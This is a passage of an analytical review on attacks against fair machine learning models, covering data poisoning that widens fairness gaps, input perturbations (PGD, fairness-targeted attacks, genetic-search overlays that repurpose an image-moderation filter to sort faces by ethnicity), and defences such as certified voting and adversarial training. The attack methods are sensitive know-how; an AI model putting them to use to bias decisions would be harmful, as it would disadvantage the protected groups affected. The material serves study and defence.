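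The attacker picks the poisoned records one at a time. Each candidate's score is a weighted sum of the model's loss on that record and the equalized odds gap that would result if all the poisoned records were copies of it. The copies are used to estimate a single record's effect on the gap, which, unlike the loss, is not a sum over individual records. The attacker adds the record with the highest score, updates a surrogate model and repeats.

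On COMPAS, with race as the protected trait, the attacker mostly chose people from the smaller group with that group's rarer label. A rough count shows why this works. The clean training set has 2,111 records, of which about 152 are positives from the smaller group. Poisoning at 10% adds 211 records. Suppose these are all hard-to-predict positives from the smaller group, and the model gets every one of them wrong and every genuine record right. The smaller group's true-positive rate on the training data would then be 152 out of 363, or 42%, compared with 100% for the larger group, a gap of 0.58. Chang and colleagues measured a gap of 0.54 when they trained an unconstrained model on the poisoned data.

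An unconstrained model doesn't have to close that gap in true positive rates, and the one tested misclassified almost all the poisoned records. A constrained model has to close it, either by fitting the poisoned records or by misclassifying more of the larger group's positives. Lowering the larger group's rate to 42% means misclassifying about 390 of its 671 positives, which would lower accuracy on the clean data by 18 points. This equalises the rates on the poisoned data. The test data contain no poison, so there the smaller group's rate returns to close to 100% while the larger group's stays at about 42%, which reverses the gap.

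The table shows test results before and after adversarial sampling with a 10% budget. The last row gives results for the method of Hardt and colleagues, which adjusts a trained model's decisions, partly at random, until the gap on the training data is zero.

| Limit on the gap | COMPAS accuracy | COMPAS gap | Adult accuracy | Adult gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7% → 87.6% | 0.21 → 0.26 | 94.3% → 94.0% | 0.07 → 0.06 |
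| 0.1 | 94.0% → 80.6% | 0.11 → 0.29 | 94.3% → 92.5% | 0.07 → 0.06 |
| 0.01 | 93.5% → 73.1% | 0.06 → 0.37 | 93.8% → 92.2% | 0.04 → 0.07 |
| 0 (adjusted afterwards) | 87.4% → 71.6% | 0.07 → 0.53 | 92.7% → 90.1% | 0.03 → 0.19 |

On COMPAS, tighter limits led to larger gaps under attack, and all three constrained models ended up less fair than the unconstrained one. The last row's 16-point loss of accuracy and gap of 0.53 are close to the rough count above.

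The effect on Adult was much smaller. Chang and colleagues say that they saw the same patterns there, and this is true of adversarial labelling. With the limit at 0.01, accuracy fell to 81%, about the same as a model that always predicts the most common label. With true labels, only the strictest method became clearly less fair. One reason is that the attacker ran out of high-earning women to add. They are the smallest combination of group and label, and those in the pool amount to only 7.7% of the clean data.

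The COMPAS figures probably overstate the danger too. Chang and colleagues took the 40% of records that were hardest to predict out of the clean training and test data and put them in the attacker's pool. Removing them raised accuracy from about 67% to 94%. A real model would already have trained on those hard cases, so adding a few more would change it less. The attacker's selection still matters. With the limit at 0.01, hard records picked at random cut accuracy only to 88%, while those the attacker selected cut it to 73%.

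### Damaging accuracy or fairness

Chang's attacker mainly wants the model to make errors, and the unfairness is largely a by-product. Van, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning*, let the attacker choose between the two. They score each candidate record by

α × (accuracy loss) + (1 − α) × γ × (fairness gap)

where γ puts the two terms on the same scale. At α = 1 the attacker cares only about accuracy, and at α = 0 only about unfairness. Van and colleagues also measure what a record adds to the poison chosen so far, instead of imagining copies of it.

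They also tested the attack on support vector machines, again with a filtered version of COMPAS and a 10% budget. With a limit of 0.05 on the equalized odds gap, the clean model was 94.8% accurate with a gap of 0.08. Sampling at α = 0 cut accuracy to 80.2% and raised the gap to 0.19. Sampling at α = 1 cut accuracy about as much, to 79.6%, but lowered the gap to 0.06, leaving the model slightly fairer than the clean one. The attack was hardest to notice when it could also change a yes-or-no field in the records it added. At α = 0, this version raised the gap to 0.21 but lowered accuracy by only five points.

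Van and colleagues also tested a constraint on demographic parity, and the danger of tight limits largely disappeared in that case. The table shows the gap before and after sampling at α = 0.

| Constraint | Limit 0.12 | Limit 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds gap | 0.108 → 0.126 | 0.082 → 0.185 |
| Demographic parity gap | 0.175 → 0.195 | 0.095 → 0.099 |

Under the parity constraint, the model with the tighter limit remained fairer after the attack, plausibly because parity compares whole groups. On COMPAS, 211 poison records would be 58% of the smaller group's positives but only 20% of the whole group, so the attacker has less influence. But even without an attack, tightening the parity limit from 0.12 to 0.05 cut accuracy from 89% to 77%.

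The size of the equalized odds effect is also uncertain. When Van and colleagues ran Chang's sampling attack, the gaps under the strictest constraints were about 0.15, far below the 0.37 and 0.53 in Chang's table. They used a different type of classifier, and the procedure they describe matches the weaker of Chang's two algorithms, which produced gaps of only 0.21 and 0.25 in Chang's tests.

Constrained models may also be easier to fool after training. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed how defences against one risk affect others, and concluded that group fairness makes both poisoning and evasion easier. They explain that evasion becomes easier because a model trained to treat groups equally memorises some records from minority groups, which leaves training records closer to the decision boundary, so a smaller change to the input is enough to flip a decision. The survey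 cites one paper for evasion and four for poisoning, but two of those four appear to be by Solans, Mehrabi and their colleagues, whose attacks do not depend on the victim using a fairness constraint.

### What can a learner guarantee?

A fairness constraint designed with the attacker in mind can do better. In *Fair Classification with Adversarial Perturbations*, Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2021) consider an attacker who sees all the training data, knows the learning algorithm, and can choose any fraction η of the records and change their group labels. As in the four-fifths rule, they measure fairness by the ratio of the lowest group approval rate to the highest, which the learner wants to be at least τ.

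Such an attacker can defeat an ordinary constraint by changing group labels. For example, suppose a model approves 30 of 100 applicants in group 1 and 450 of 900 in group 2. The ratio of the lower approval rate to the higher is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. The attacker then relabels 40 refused members of group 1 as members of group 2. The model's decisions stay the same, but group 1 now appears to have 30 approvals among 60 people and group 2 appears to have 450 among 940, which raises the ratio to about 0.96.

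Celis and colleagues have the learner minimise the error on the altered data subject to two conditions, given here without a small allowance for sampling error:

1. ratio on the altered data ≥ τ × ((1 − η/λ) / (1 + η/λ))²
2. for every group, (approved members of the group) / (all records) ≥ λ − η

Here λ comes from the assumption that, under the best fair classifier, the approved members of each group make up at least a share λ of the whole population. A large group can fail this condition if very few of its members are approved. The learner must also know λ and η, at least roughly.

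The first condition loosens the target so that the attacker's changes cannot rule out the best fair classifier. The second excludes classifiers that approve so few members of some group that the attacker could easily fake the ratio. In the example, approved members of group 1 are 3% of the records, and the attacker altered 4%.

If η is below λ/2 and there is enough data, the resulting classifier's error is at most about 2η above that of the best fair classifier. (Altering a share η of the records can shift any classifier's measured error by at most η, and the proof compares two classifiers.) Its true ratio is at least about

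τ − 8ητ / (λ − 2η)

The same guarantee holds if the attacker can rewrite labels and other fields as well.

Celis and colleagues give an example in which the smallest group is 20% of the population and the classifier approves at least half of each group, so λ = 0.1. With a target of 0.8, an attacker who alters 0.1% of the records can push the ratio no lower than 0.73. If the attacker alters 1%, the formula gives zero, which is no guarantee. Putting the same numbers through the steps of the proof gives a better floor of about 0.32, still far below the target. With two groups, λ cannot exceed 0.5, so the formula is useful only for η below 5%. Chang's 211 poison records would exceed that limit, at 9% of the final training set.

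Celis and colleagues also prove limits for any algorithm, which hold for the approval-rate ratio and all but very simple families of classifiers. No algorithm can guarantee an error less than η above the best fair classifier's, so their guarantee of 2η is within a factor of two of optimal. An algorithm also can't guarantee to come much closer to the fairness target than η/λ unless it allows a far larger error, nearly 25 percentage points above the best when η is small. The proofs construct several populations that the attacker can make look identical. No single classifier is good for all of them, although each has a good one, so the learner must fail on at least one population.

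The fairness bound grows with η/λ at the same rate as this limit, but the constants differ by a factor of about 80 to 160, so a much better guarantee may be possible. The assumption about λ is unavoidable, however. Without it, and with a target of 0.8, no algorithm can guarantee both an error less than 50 points above the best and a ratio above 0.5, no matter how few records the attacker alters.

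In tests on COMPAS with sex as the protected trait, an attacker changed the recorded sex in 3.5% of the records. The method reached a fairness ratio of 0.92 and an accuracy of 60%, compared with 0.80 and 67% for an unconstrained model. A second attack gave similar results. Celis and colleagues say that neither attack was meant to be the worst possible, so these results are better evidence of how much accuracy the method loses than of how well it resists attack.

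### Voting over separate slices of data

Another kind of guarantee covers individual decisions. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) split the training data into k slices, train one model on each slice, and combine their predictions by vote. A fixed rule assigns each record to a slice based on that record alone, so adding or removing one record changes one slice, one model and at most one vote.

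Suppose 101 models vote on a loan, with 70 for approval and 31 for refusal. An attacker who adds 19 records can flip at most 19 votes, which would leave 51 to 50 for approval, so the decision has a certificate of 19. In general, the certificate is half the winning margin, rounded down, with a small correction for ties. Altering an existing record counts as two changes, a removal and an addition.

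The number of changes the vote can withstand varies greatly with the task. Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of the test images against more than 500 added images on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

These certificates also limit how far poison can widen a fairness gap. The derivation that follows is not Levine and Feizi's. Fix the number of records that the attacker may add or remove, and a set of people on whom to measure the gap. Let u_A be the share of group A whose decisions have certificates below that number, and define u_B in the same way. The attacker cannot change any other decision. Group A's approval rate can therefore move by at most u_A and group B's by at most u_B, so

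new parity gap ≤ old parity gap + u_A + u_B

If a share u of each group is uncertified, the gap can grow by at most 2u. The same argument works for the equal opportunity gap if u_A and u_B are calculated only among deserving people.

Suppose the vote approves 60% of group A and 50% of group B, and the decisions for 8% of A and 12% of B are uncertified. The gap in approval rates can then be at most 0.10 + 0.08 + 0.12 = 0.30. The limit is tighter if we count only the changes that widen the gap, which are refusals in A becoming approvals and approvals in B becoming refusals. If 4% of A have uncertified refusals and 5% of B have uncertified approvals, the gap can be at most 0.10 + 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.19.

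A bank can use this bound even if its data are already poisoned. The certificates identify which decisions would have been the same without the poisoning, as long as the attacker made no more than the assumed number of changes. But the bound does not cover bias in the unpoisoned data.

Small groups may get the weakest protection. In Chang's version of Adult, only about 400 of the 15,385 training records are high-earning women, so each of 100 slices would contain about four. Models trained on so few examples may disagree about such people, and when the vote is close, the certificate covers fewer poison records. A fairness constraint can also invalidate the certificate if it is fitted to all the training data, because a single poison record could then affect every decision. A bank can avoid this by applying the constraint separately within each slice.

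### When several lenders train together

In federated learning, the server can try to limit unfairness by giving some participants' updates less weight when it averages them. FairFed, a method from 2023, compares each participant's disparity, measured by the equal opportunity gap, with the average across participants. According to Trivedi and colleagues, it gives more weight to participants close to the average and less to those far from it.

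An attacker can exploit this rule without lying about its disparity. It trains a model whose disparity matches the published average, so its distance from the average is zero and its weight rises even though the model is unfair.

The attack has a built-in limit, because the average includes the attacker's own score. Let w be the attacker's share of all the data, F its disparity, and H the average disparity of the honest participants, weighted by the size of their data. Matching the average means

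F = wF + (1 − w)H, so F = H

To match the average, the attacker must be exactly as unfair as the honest participants are on average. If they are all perfectly fair, the attacker must be perfectly fair too.

Trivedi and colleagues tested the attack with three participants. On German credit, the attacker matched the average almost exactly, and its weight rose from 0.342 to 0.349. To do this, it gave up most of its bias, with a disparity of 0.145 compared with 0.696 in an all-out attack. On Adult and a Taiwanese credit card dataset, the honest participants were less fair and the attacker kept about 60% of its possible disparity, but it did not match the average within the 16 rounds of training.

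Their own method, Fairis, does not use the average. It gives a participant with disparity F a weight proportional to c − F, where c is slightly above 1. With c = 1.01 and disparities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, the last participant gets about 15% of the weight instead of a third. A participant's weight always falls as its disparity rises, but never reaches zero. The server also caps the size of each update, because an attacker could otherwise offset a small weight with a huge update.

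On the Taiwanese data, Fairis cut an attacker's weight from 0.333 to 0.198 when the attacker's accuracy was within a point of normal. On Adult, it failed against all but the strongest attack. The honest participants' models were so unfair that the attacker looked fair by comparison and received slightly more than a third of the weight. Reducing the attacker's weight also doesn't guarantee fairer models for the honest participants. In a stronger attack on the Taiwanese data, their disparity stayed between 0.41 and 0.54 under every method.

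The guarantees also assume that participants report their disparity scores honestly, but an attacker could report zero and get the full weight of a fair participant. Digital signatures would not help, because they prove only who sent a score. Trivedi and colleagues call this the sharpest limitation of their work, and suggest cryptographic proofs or spot checks of the scores.

Even honestly reported scores can hide a disparity. Suppose one lender has 99 creditworthy applicants from group A and one from group B, and approves them all. A second lender has one from A and 99 from B, and refuses them all. Each lender approves both groups at the same rate and so reports a disparity of zero, but together they approve 99% of A's creditworthy applicants and 1% of B's.

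## How can small changes to an input shift decisions between groups?

Poisoning works only if someone trains a model on the attacker's data. An evasion attack alters the inputs without changing the model. A classifier divides all possible inputs into regions, one for each label, and the border between two regions is the *decision boundary*. An input near the boundary needs only a small change to cross it and get the other label.

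For a linear classifier, the size of that push is easy to calculate. Suppose a bank approves anyone whose score is above zero, where

score = 0.5 × income − 0.3 × debt + 0.2 × years in job

and each field is measured in standard deviations from the average. An attacker who can change every field by up to ε does the most damage by lowering income and years in job by ε and raising debt by ε. The score then falls by ε × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) = ε. With ε = 0.3, an applicant who scored 0.25 is now refused, while one who scored 0.4 is still approved. If more of group B's approved applicants score between 0 and 0.3, the same push costs group B more loans.

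### Groups at different distances from the boundary

Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, call this difference between groups *robustness bias*. In their toy example, a classifier labels every point correctly, but an attacker could change the decision for 70% of one group and only 30% of the other. A second classifier also labels every point correctly, and the attacker could change the decision for 30% of each group. Both classifiers have an equalized odds gap of zero, so an audit on unaltered inputs would not reveal the difference between them.

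To compare groups, Nanda and colleagues plot a curve for each group P:

I_P(τ) = the share of P that the model labels correctly and that lies further than τ from the boundary

If one group's curve falls faster than the others as τ grows, that group is easier to attack. A neural network's decision boundary is too complicated to measure distances to it exactly, so researchers estimate them in two ways. The first is to run an attack that looks for the smallest change that flips the label. The true distance cannot be larger than the change the attack finds. The second is *randomised smoothing*, which averages a model's predictions over many noisy copies of an input and gives a distance within which the averaged prediction will almost certainly stay the same.

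Nanda and colleagues applied these estimates to networks that predict a person's age bracket from a photo in UTKFace, a dataset of faces labelled by age, gender and ethnicity. In every network, photos of Black people tended to be less robust and photos of Asian people more robust. The pattern for people aged 15 to 25 or over 60 differed between networks. They conclude that robustness bias depends on both the data and the model.

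The estimates are rough. Nanda and colleagues tested each method on 151 groups, most of them image classes rather than groups of people. They used exact distances to check whether the method correctly identified which groups were more robust than the rest. The smallest-change attacks were right for 125 groups and randomised smoothing for only 101, while guessing would be right for about 75.

Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *On the Effects of Fairness to Adversarial Vulnerability* that the groups' distances to the boundary are also key to when training for fairness makes a model easier to attack.

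### Projected gradient descent

The standard way to find a damaging push is *projected gradient descent* (PGD). Despite the name, the attacker climbs the loss instead of descending it:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α × sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

Here xₜ is the altered input after t steps, y is the correct label, L is the model's loss and α is the step size.

1. Start from the original input, or from a random point within ε of it.
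2. Calculate the gradient, which shows for each field whether raising it would increase or reduce the loss.
3. Move every field by α in the direction that increases the loss. The sign function keeps the direction and discards the gradient's size.
4. Pull any field that has moved more than ε from its original value back to that limit. This is the projection, Π.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps.

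PGD needs gradients, so the attacker must have white-box access or use a surrogate model. To test their models, Rivas and Frank used ten steps of ε/5 each, enough to cross the permitted range from one side to the other. Their attack was designed only to reduce accuracy, but it also widened the parity gap of ordinary models on the Adult dataset by about five points.

However, attacking accuracy is an unreliable way to make a model unfair. If the attack succeeds completely, every prediction is wrong, so both groups have a true-positive rate of 0 and a false-positive rate of 1, and the equalized odds gap is zero. An attacker who wants a gap does better to replace L with the gap itself.

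### Making the gap the target

Chai and Wang (2023), in *To Be Robust and to Be Fair*, do this for two measures. Their *disparate impact attack* maximises

|average score in group A − average score in group B|

where a score is the model's probability of a favourable decision. This is a smooth version of the demographic parity gap. If group A starts with the higher average, raising the score of anyone in A widens the gap, and so does lowering the score of anyone in B. The attack therefore amounts to pushing everyone in A up and everyone in B down. The attacker needs to know each person's group but not their correct label.

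The attack pushes deserving people in B and undeserving people in A towards the wrong decision, as an attack on accuracy would. It pushes everyone else towards the right decision, which makes correct decisions more secure and can even correct mistakes. For example, the model may now approve a deserving person in A whom it had refused. These corrections offset some of the new errors, so fairness may change a lot while accuracy falls only a little.

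The *equalized odds attack* compares deserving people with deserving people and undeserving people with undeserving people, then adds the two differences:

|A's average − B's average, among the deserving| + |A's average − B's average, among the undeserving|

The maximum is 2, whereas the equalized odds gap defined earlier takes the larger difference and cannot exceed 1.

A complete disparate impact attack is also a complete equalized odds attack, because accepting everyone in group A and rejecting everyone in group B makes both differences as large as possible.

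The reverse does not hold. Suppose that, before the attack, A has the higher average among the deserving and B has the higher average among the undeserving. The equalized odds attack widens both differences by pushing A's deserving people up and its undeserving people down, and doing the opposite in B. If it succeeds completely, every decision in A is right and every decision in B is wrong. The sum is again 2, but the parity gap can be zero, as in the earlier example of a model that approves exactly the repayers in A and the non-repayers in B.

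Chai and Wang also state that the equalized odds objective is always at least some fixed multiple of the disparate impact objective. That cannot be true in general. If 60% of A and 40% of B would repay, a perfect model has a parity gap of 0.2 and an equalized odds gap of zero. A weaker statement does hold, and it follows from the general form of Rivas and Frank's formula, which allows the groups to repay at different rates:

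equalized odds gap ≥ parity gap − (difference between the groups' shares of deserving people)

A partial disparate impact attack therefore has to open an equalized odds gap once it pushes the parity gap above that difference.

### How large are the effects?

The most dramatic result comes from CelebA, a set of 202,599 celebrity photos. Chai and Wang trained a model to predict each person's gender and used age as the protected trait. Changes to the input of at most 0.1 raised the gap in true-positive rates between young and old people from 0.03 to 0.86.

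Ordinary models also became much less fair on COMPAS and German credit. The next table shows results for models that Chai and Wang partly protected by training them on attacked inputs and adjusting the training labels for fairness. Each cell gives accuracy and then the parity gap under the disparate impact attack.

| Largest change allowed | COMPAS | German credit | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5%, 0.07 | 72.4%, 0.06 | 87%, 0.05 |
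| 0.1 | 60.7%, 0.40 | 71.0%, 0.17 | 83%, 0.16 |
| 0.2 | 60.7%, 0.59 | 68.0%, 0.30 | 76%, 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 58.6%, 0.84 | 66.0%, 0.67 | 62%, 0.44 |

On COMPAS, the strongest attack multiplied the parity gap by twelve and lowered accuracy by only four points. The positive label appears to mean "will reoffend", so the attack harmed the people whose scores it raised. Before the attack, the model wrongly flagged about 9% of both Black and white defendants who did not reoffend. With input changes of up to 0.1, it wrongly flagged 44% of these Black defendants and none of the white ones.

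The protection on COMPAS and German credit was weak because Chai and Wang trained those models against changes of at most 0.005 and 0.01, respectively. They trained the CelebA model against changes of up to 0.1, and at that level its gap in true-positive rates was 0.14 instead of 0.86.

The attack can make unrealistic changes because it limits only their size. For example, it can give a yes-or-no field a value between yes and no. Rivas and Frank avoid this by limiting which fields can change. The attacker also has to alter many people's inputs, in opposite directions for the two groups. A single applicant can change only their own form, so a realistic attacker is someone who handles everyone's data, such as a broker who submits applications or an employee who prepares them.

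A later conference paper by Chai, Jang and colleagues (2025), *On the Alignment between Fairness and Accuracy*, also reports that small changes to an input can make a seemingly fair model unfair. Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2023) report in *On Adversarial Robustness of Demographic Fairness in Face Attribute Recognition* that their own fairness attack works on several types of network that classify faces.

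### Altering inputs to make decisions fairer

The same technique can reduce bias. In *Fairness-aware Adversarial Perturbation Towards Bias Mitigation for Deployed Deep Models*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2022) wanted to make a trained face classifier fairer without retraining it. They split the classifier into one part that turns a photo into a list of features and another that turns those features into a label, and froze both.

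They then trained two new networks against each other. The *discriminator* tries to tell from the features whether the person is a man or a woman. The *generator* makes a small change to the photo, at most 0.05 per pixel value, and learns to minimise

−(discriminator's error) − α × (discriminator's uncertainty) + β × (classifier's error on the label)

The last term keeps the classifier accurate. The middle term rewards uncertainty in the discriminator, which moves everyone's features towards the boundary between the genders, where they give little information about a person's gender. Without this term, the generator could maximise the discriminator's error by making men's features look like women's and women's like men's, which would leave the groups just as far apart.

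The table shows results for ordinary models on CelebA, with gender as the protected trait. The last column measures equalized odds by combining the differences in false-positive and false-negative rates.

| Label | Accuracy | Parity gap | Equalized odds measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 92.6% → 92.5% | 0.17 → 0.14 | 0.08 → 0.03 |
| Attractive | 82.4% → 79.7% | 0.50 → 0.27 | 0.57 → 0.06 |
| Blond hair | 95.6% → 94.5% | 0.18 → 0.13 | 0.53 → 0.10 |

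The decisions depended much less on gender but did not become independent of it. The parity gap fell less than the equalized odds measure. This is expected if the labels are more common in one group, because the generator also has to keep the labels correct.

Training the generator requires access to the classifier's internals. Wang and colleagues also trained the generator on their own models, then tested the altered photos on smile detectors sold by Alibaba and Baidu, which they could only query. The equalized odds measure fell from about 0.10 to 0.04 for both companies, while accuracy fell by 0.3 points for Alibaba and 2.9 for Baidu. Wang and colleagues describe this black-box use as a side product and say the method is still impractical for commercial services of this kind.

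*Test-Time Collective Action* (Bhange, Aïvodji and Creager, 2026) presents a method for users who can only query the service. The users pool their queries, train a surrogate model on the answers, and compute one small alteration for each label that the service often gets wrong. Anyone whose photo belongs under that label adds the alteration before uploading it. The alteration pushes the photo towards its correct label, whereas the generator of Wang and colleagues hides the user's group.

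Bhange and colleagues compared pooling with individual attacks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photos of 100 kinds of object, using 1,000 photos from the classes the service handled worst. Pooling 22,000 queries brought accuracy on those photos to 83%. Separate attacks on each photo reached 98% but took about 2.3 million queries in total. They also report better results for the worst-served groups on FairFace, a dataset of faces labelled by race, gender and age.

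Users must already know the correct label to choose the right alteration. This is harmless when people want a service to tag their own photos correctly. But a loan applicant who expects to default could just as easily choose the alteration meant for people who will repay, and the bank couldn't tell from the input alone.

### Turning a moderation filter into a sorter of faces

Altered inputs can also make a model do a task it was not trained for. In *Everyone's a little bit racist*, Cerreta and Costa (2026) targeted Falconsai's image-moderation classifier, which labels images "normal" or "not safe for work". They placed a fixed overlay on photos of faces, submitted them to the classifier, and read one label as "white" and the other as "Black". They call this a backdoor, although the attack does not tamper with training, as backdoor attacks usually do.

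They found the overlays with a *genetic search*, which imitates natural selection. Each overlay divides the image into rectangles and changes the brightness, colour, compression or shape of each one. The search starts with 32 random overlays and scores each by how well the classifier's answers separate two groups of 400 labelled faces each. It keeps the best overlays, combines and mutates them, and repeats this for up to 1,000 generations. Finding each overlay takes at most 32 × 800 × 1,000 queries, or about 26 million.

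The search scores overlays using only the classifier's outputs, but it concentrates mutations on the parts of the image that most affect those outputs. The method Cerreta and Costa cite for finding those parts uses gradients, so an attacker who could only send queries would need a surrogate model for that step.

They ran the search three times for each trait and tested the best overlays on 1,000 new faces, where guessing would be right half the time. The three overlays for ethnicity sorted Black and white faces with 73%, 84% and 86% accuracy. For gender, and for age (25 and under against over 25), accuracy was only 64% to 66%. A weighted vote of the three overlays for each trait raised accuracy slightly, to 87% for ethnicity, 69% for gender and 68% for age.

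The experiment shows that the filter's output can carry information about ethnicity once an overlay has altered the image. A plausible explanation is that the overlay moves all the faces close to the decision boundary, where a small difference such as skin tone decides which side they fall on. That would also explain why age and gender were harder. The experiment does not show that the filter treats anyone unfairly in normal use. Cerreta and Costa never changed the model, so its decisions about other users' images stayed the same.

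The method does not need social bias to work. In another test, Cerreta and Costa made a classifier of handwritten digits tell the letter A from the letter B with 96% accuracy. However, they noticed that in all 12 runs on ethnicity, the overlays assigned white faces to "not safe for work". They suggest that this might reflect an imbalance in the filter's training data, but say the result is not enough to establish one.

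It is also unclear why an attacker would bother. The search drew on 7,000 labelled faces, enough for an attacker to train their own classifier. Cerreta and Costa answer that the attacker uses the victim's computers for free and shifts the blame to the victim. The computing saved would have to outweigh the effort of the search. Each run took about five hours on a desktop computer that could query the model without restriction. At ten queries a second, 26 million queries would take a month.

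Cerreta and Costa conclude that operators currently cannot effectively stop such attacks. They showed that simple image processing is not enough, because shifting, blurring, compressing or brightening the altered photos lowered accuracy by at most 2.1 points. But they did not test query limits or systems that detect suspicious series of similar images, and they acknowledge that query limits would plausibly make the search take far more resources.

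## Does adversarial training make decisions fairer?

*Adversarial training* is the standard defence against evasion attacks. Developers attack the model while they train it, and train it on the altered inputs. They look for the parameters θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

Here f is the model with parameters θ, x is an input, y is its correct label, and δ is the attacker's change to the input, which cannot exceed ε. The attacker solves the inner maximum to find the most damaging change, and the developer solves the outer minimum to find parameters that do well even on those worst cases. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a small batch of inputs and then adjusts the parameters to classify the altered inputs correctly.

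Adversarial training requires recomputing the attacks as the network learns. Rivas and Frank attacked an ordinary neural network once and added the altered records to the training data. Under a new attack, the resulting network's average accuracy on the two labels fell from 79% to 4%. When they recomputed the attacks throughout training, it stayed at 74%.

For a linear classifier, the inner problem can be solved exactly. The worst push moves the score by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights, as in the earlier loan example. Adversarial training therefore penalizes large weights on any field the attacker can change. This makes scores harder to push in either direction, which should also help against fairness attacks. But the formula does not include groups, so it does not penalize an existing gap between them.

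### Gaps between classes

Much of the research on "robust fairness" compares output classes, such as cats and cars, instead of groups of people. A model can be fair by one comparison and unfair by the other. Suppose a lending model correctly classifies 90% of repayers and 90% of non-repayers in group A, but only 70% of each in group B. If the groups have the same size and repay at the same rate, the model correctly classifies 80% of repayers and 80% of non-repayers overall. The gap between classes is therefore zero, but the equal opportunity gap between groups is 0.20.

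In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained networks on CIFAR-10, which has the same number of photos for each of ten classes of object. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The table shows error rates for the two hardest and two easiest classes.

| Class | Clean photos: ordinary → adversarial training | Attacked photos: ordinary → adversarial training |
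|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% → 34.8% | 100% → 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% → 26.9% | 100% → 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% → 6.4% | 100% → 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% → 6.1% | 100% → 34.3% |

Cats lost the most accuracy on clean photos and gained the least protection from attacks. Whether this is unfair depends on whether cats are compared with other classes or with how they fared under the ordinary network. That network treated all classes equally under attack only because it got every photo wrong, and adversarial training did make cats somewhat safer. The lost accuracy on clean photos is harder to justify, since the adversarially trained network is three times as likely as the ordinary one to mislabel a cat photo that nobody has attacked.

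Xu and colleagues argue that the wider gap is not just a side effect of lower overall accuracy, using two classes that follow bell curves of different widths. For example, if a measurement averages −2 in the easy class and +2 in the hard class, with standard deviations of 1 and 2, the cut-off with the fewest errors is about −0.34. It misclassifies 4.8% of the easy class and 12.1% of the hard class.

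If an attacker can move every case by up to 1 towards the other class, the best defence is to choose the cut-off as if the averages were −1 and +1, which puts it at about +0.24. On clean data, the error rate then falls to 1.3% in the easy class and rises to 18.9% in the hard class. The average error rises by less than two points, but the gap between the classes grows from 7 points to almost 18. The easy class is tightly packed, so a push of 1 would carry many of its members across the old cut-off. The new cut-off protects them but misclassifies more of the hard class. Xu and colleagues prove that the shift always goes in this direction for linear classifiers and bell curves of this kind.

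Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021) also studied accuracy class by class in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*. They warned that average accuracy can give a false sense of security because an attacker can concentrate on the weakest class. Ma, Wang and Liu (2022) report in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness* that training against larger changes makes accuracy under attack differ more between classes.

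### Helping the weakest classes

Xu and colleagues' remedy, Fair Robust Learning, checks each class's errors on held-out photos during training. It separately counts the photos that the model gets wrong without an attack and those that it gets right but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attack to succeed. If a class does worse than average by more than a set margin, the developer can give its errors more weight or train the model against larger attacks on that class.

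Putting extra weight on the first kind of error cut the worst class's error rate on clean photos by about 11 percentage points, to 22.5%. Extra weight worked less well for the second kind, boundary errors. When Xu and colleagues applied it to deer, boundary errors fell but the model misclassified more clean photos of deer. Training the model against larger attacks on deer photos avoided this. Using both extra weight and larger attacks for all classes lowered the worst class's error rate under attack from 82.7% to 69.5%, while the average error rate on clean photos rose from 15.5% to 17.0%. On a dataset of house numbers, the same combination lowered both the average and the worst-class errors.

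Later methods mostly adjust the same two settings. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) describes one that adapts the attack to each class during training, one that trains for the worst class, and one that trades robustness between similar classes. Ma and colleagues penalise the variance of the classes' errors under attack. *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) also considers which classes attacked photos are mistaken for, because some are wrongly chosen more often than others. The loss of overall accuracy may be avoidable, since *TRIX* (Medi, 2025) reports better accuracy for the worst class, with and without attacks, and no drop in overall accuracy.

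### Gaps between groups of people

There is less evidence on protected groups, and it is mixed. Rivas and Frank cite *Adversarial training negatively affects fairness* (2021) by Korn Sooksatra and Pablo Rivas, which found that, on the Adult dataset, adversarial training can increase a measure of unfairness based on equalized odds. *Fast And Fair* (2023), a research poster, reports that robust training on artificial data with two fields cut the parity gap from 0.15 to 0.025, while test accuracy fell from 78% to 73%.

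Rivas and Frank's study separates the gap an attack creates from the gap that was there before. They trained logistic regression and a small neural network with 64 hidden units on the Adult dataset, and ran everything with three random seeds, each with its own data split. They did not give the models a person's sex, and the attacker could change only the six numerical fields.

Most people in Adult earn less than $50,000, so a model that predicted this for everyone would look accurate. Such a model would score only 50% on *balanced accuracy*, which Rivas and Frank report instead. It is the average of a model's accuracy on high earners and its accuracy on everyone else. The table compares results on clean data with results under the strongest attack, which changed each field by up to 0.3 standard deviations. Gaps are the value for men minus the value for women, in percentage points.

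| Model and training | Balanced accuracy, clean → attacked | Parity gap, clean → attacked | Opportunity gap, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, ordinary | 76.4% → 64.1% | 19.0 → 23.9 | 12.2 → 14.0 |
| Logistic, adversarial | 74.0% → 71.9% | 18.5 → 19.2 | 17.3 → 16.1 |
| Network, ordinary | 78.3% → 62.8% | 18.6 → 24.2 | 8.0 → 6.4 |
| Network, adversarial | 77.5% → 74.2% | 18.3 → 18.9 | 8.7 → 9.9 |

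Without a defence, the attack cut balanced accuracy by 12.3 points for logistic regression and 15.5 for the network, and widened the parity gap by 4.9 and 5.6 points respectively. The gap grew because the attack created many more false positives among men. For logistic regression, the share of lower-earning men labelled as high earners rose from about 10% to 27%, while the share for women rose from 2% to 7%.

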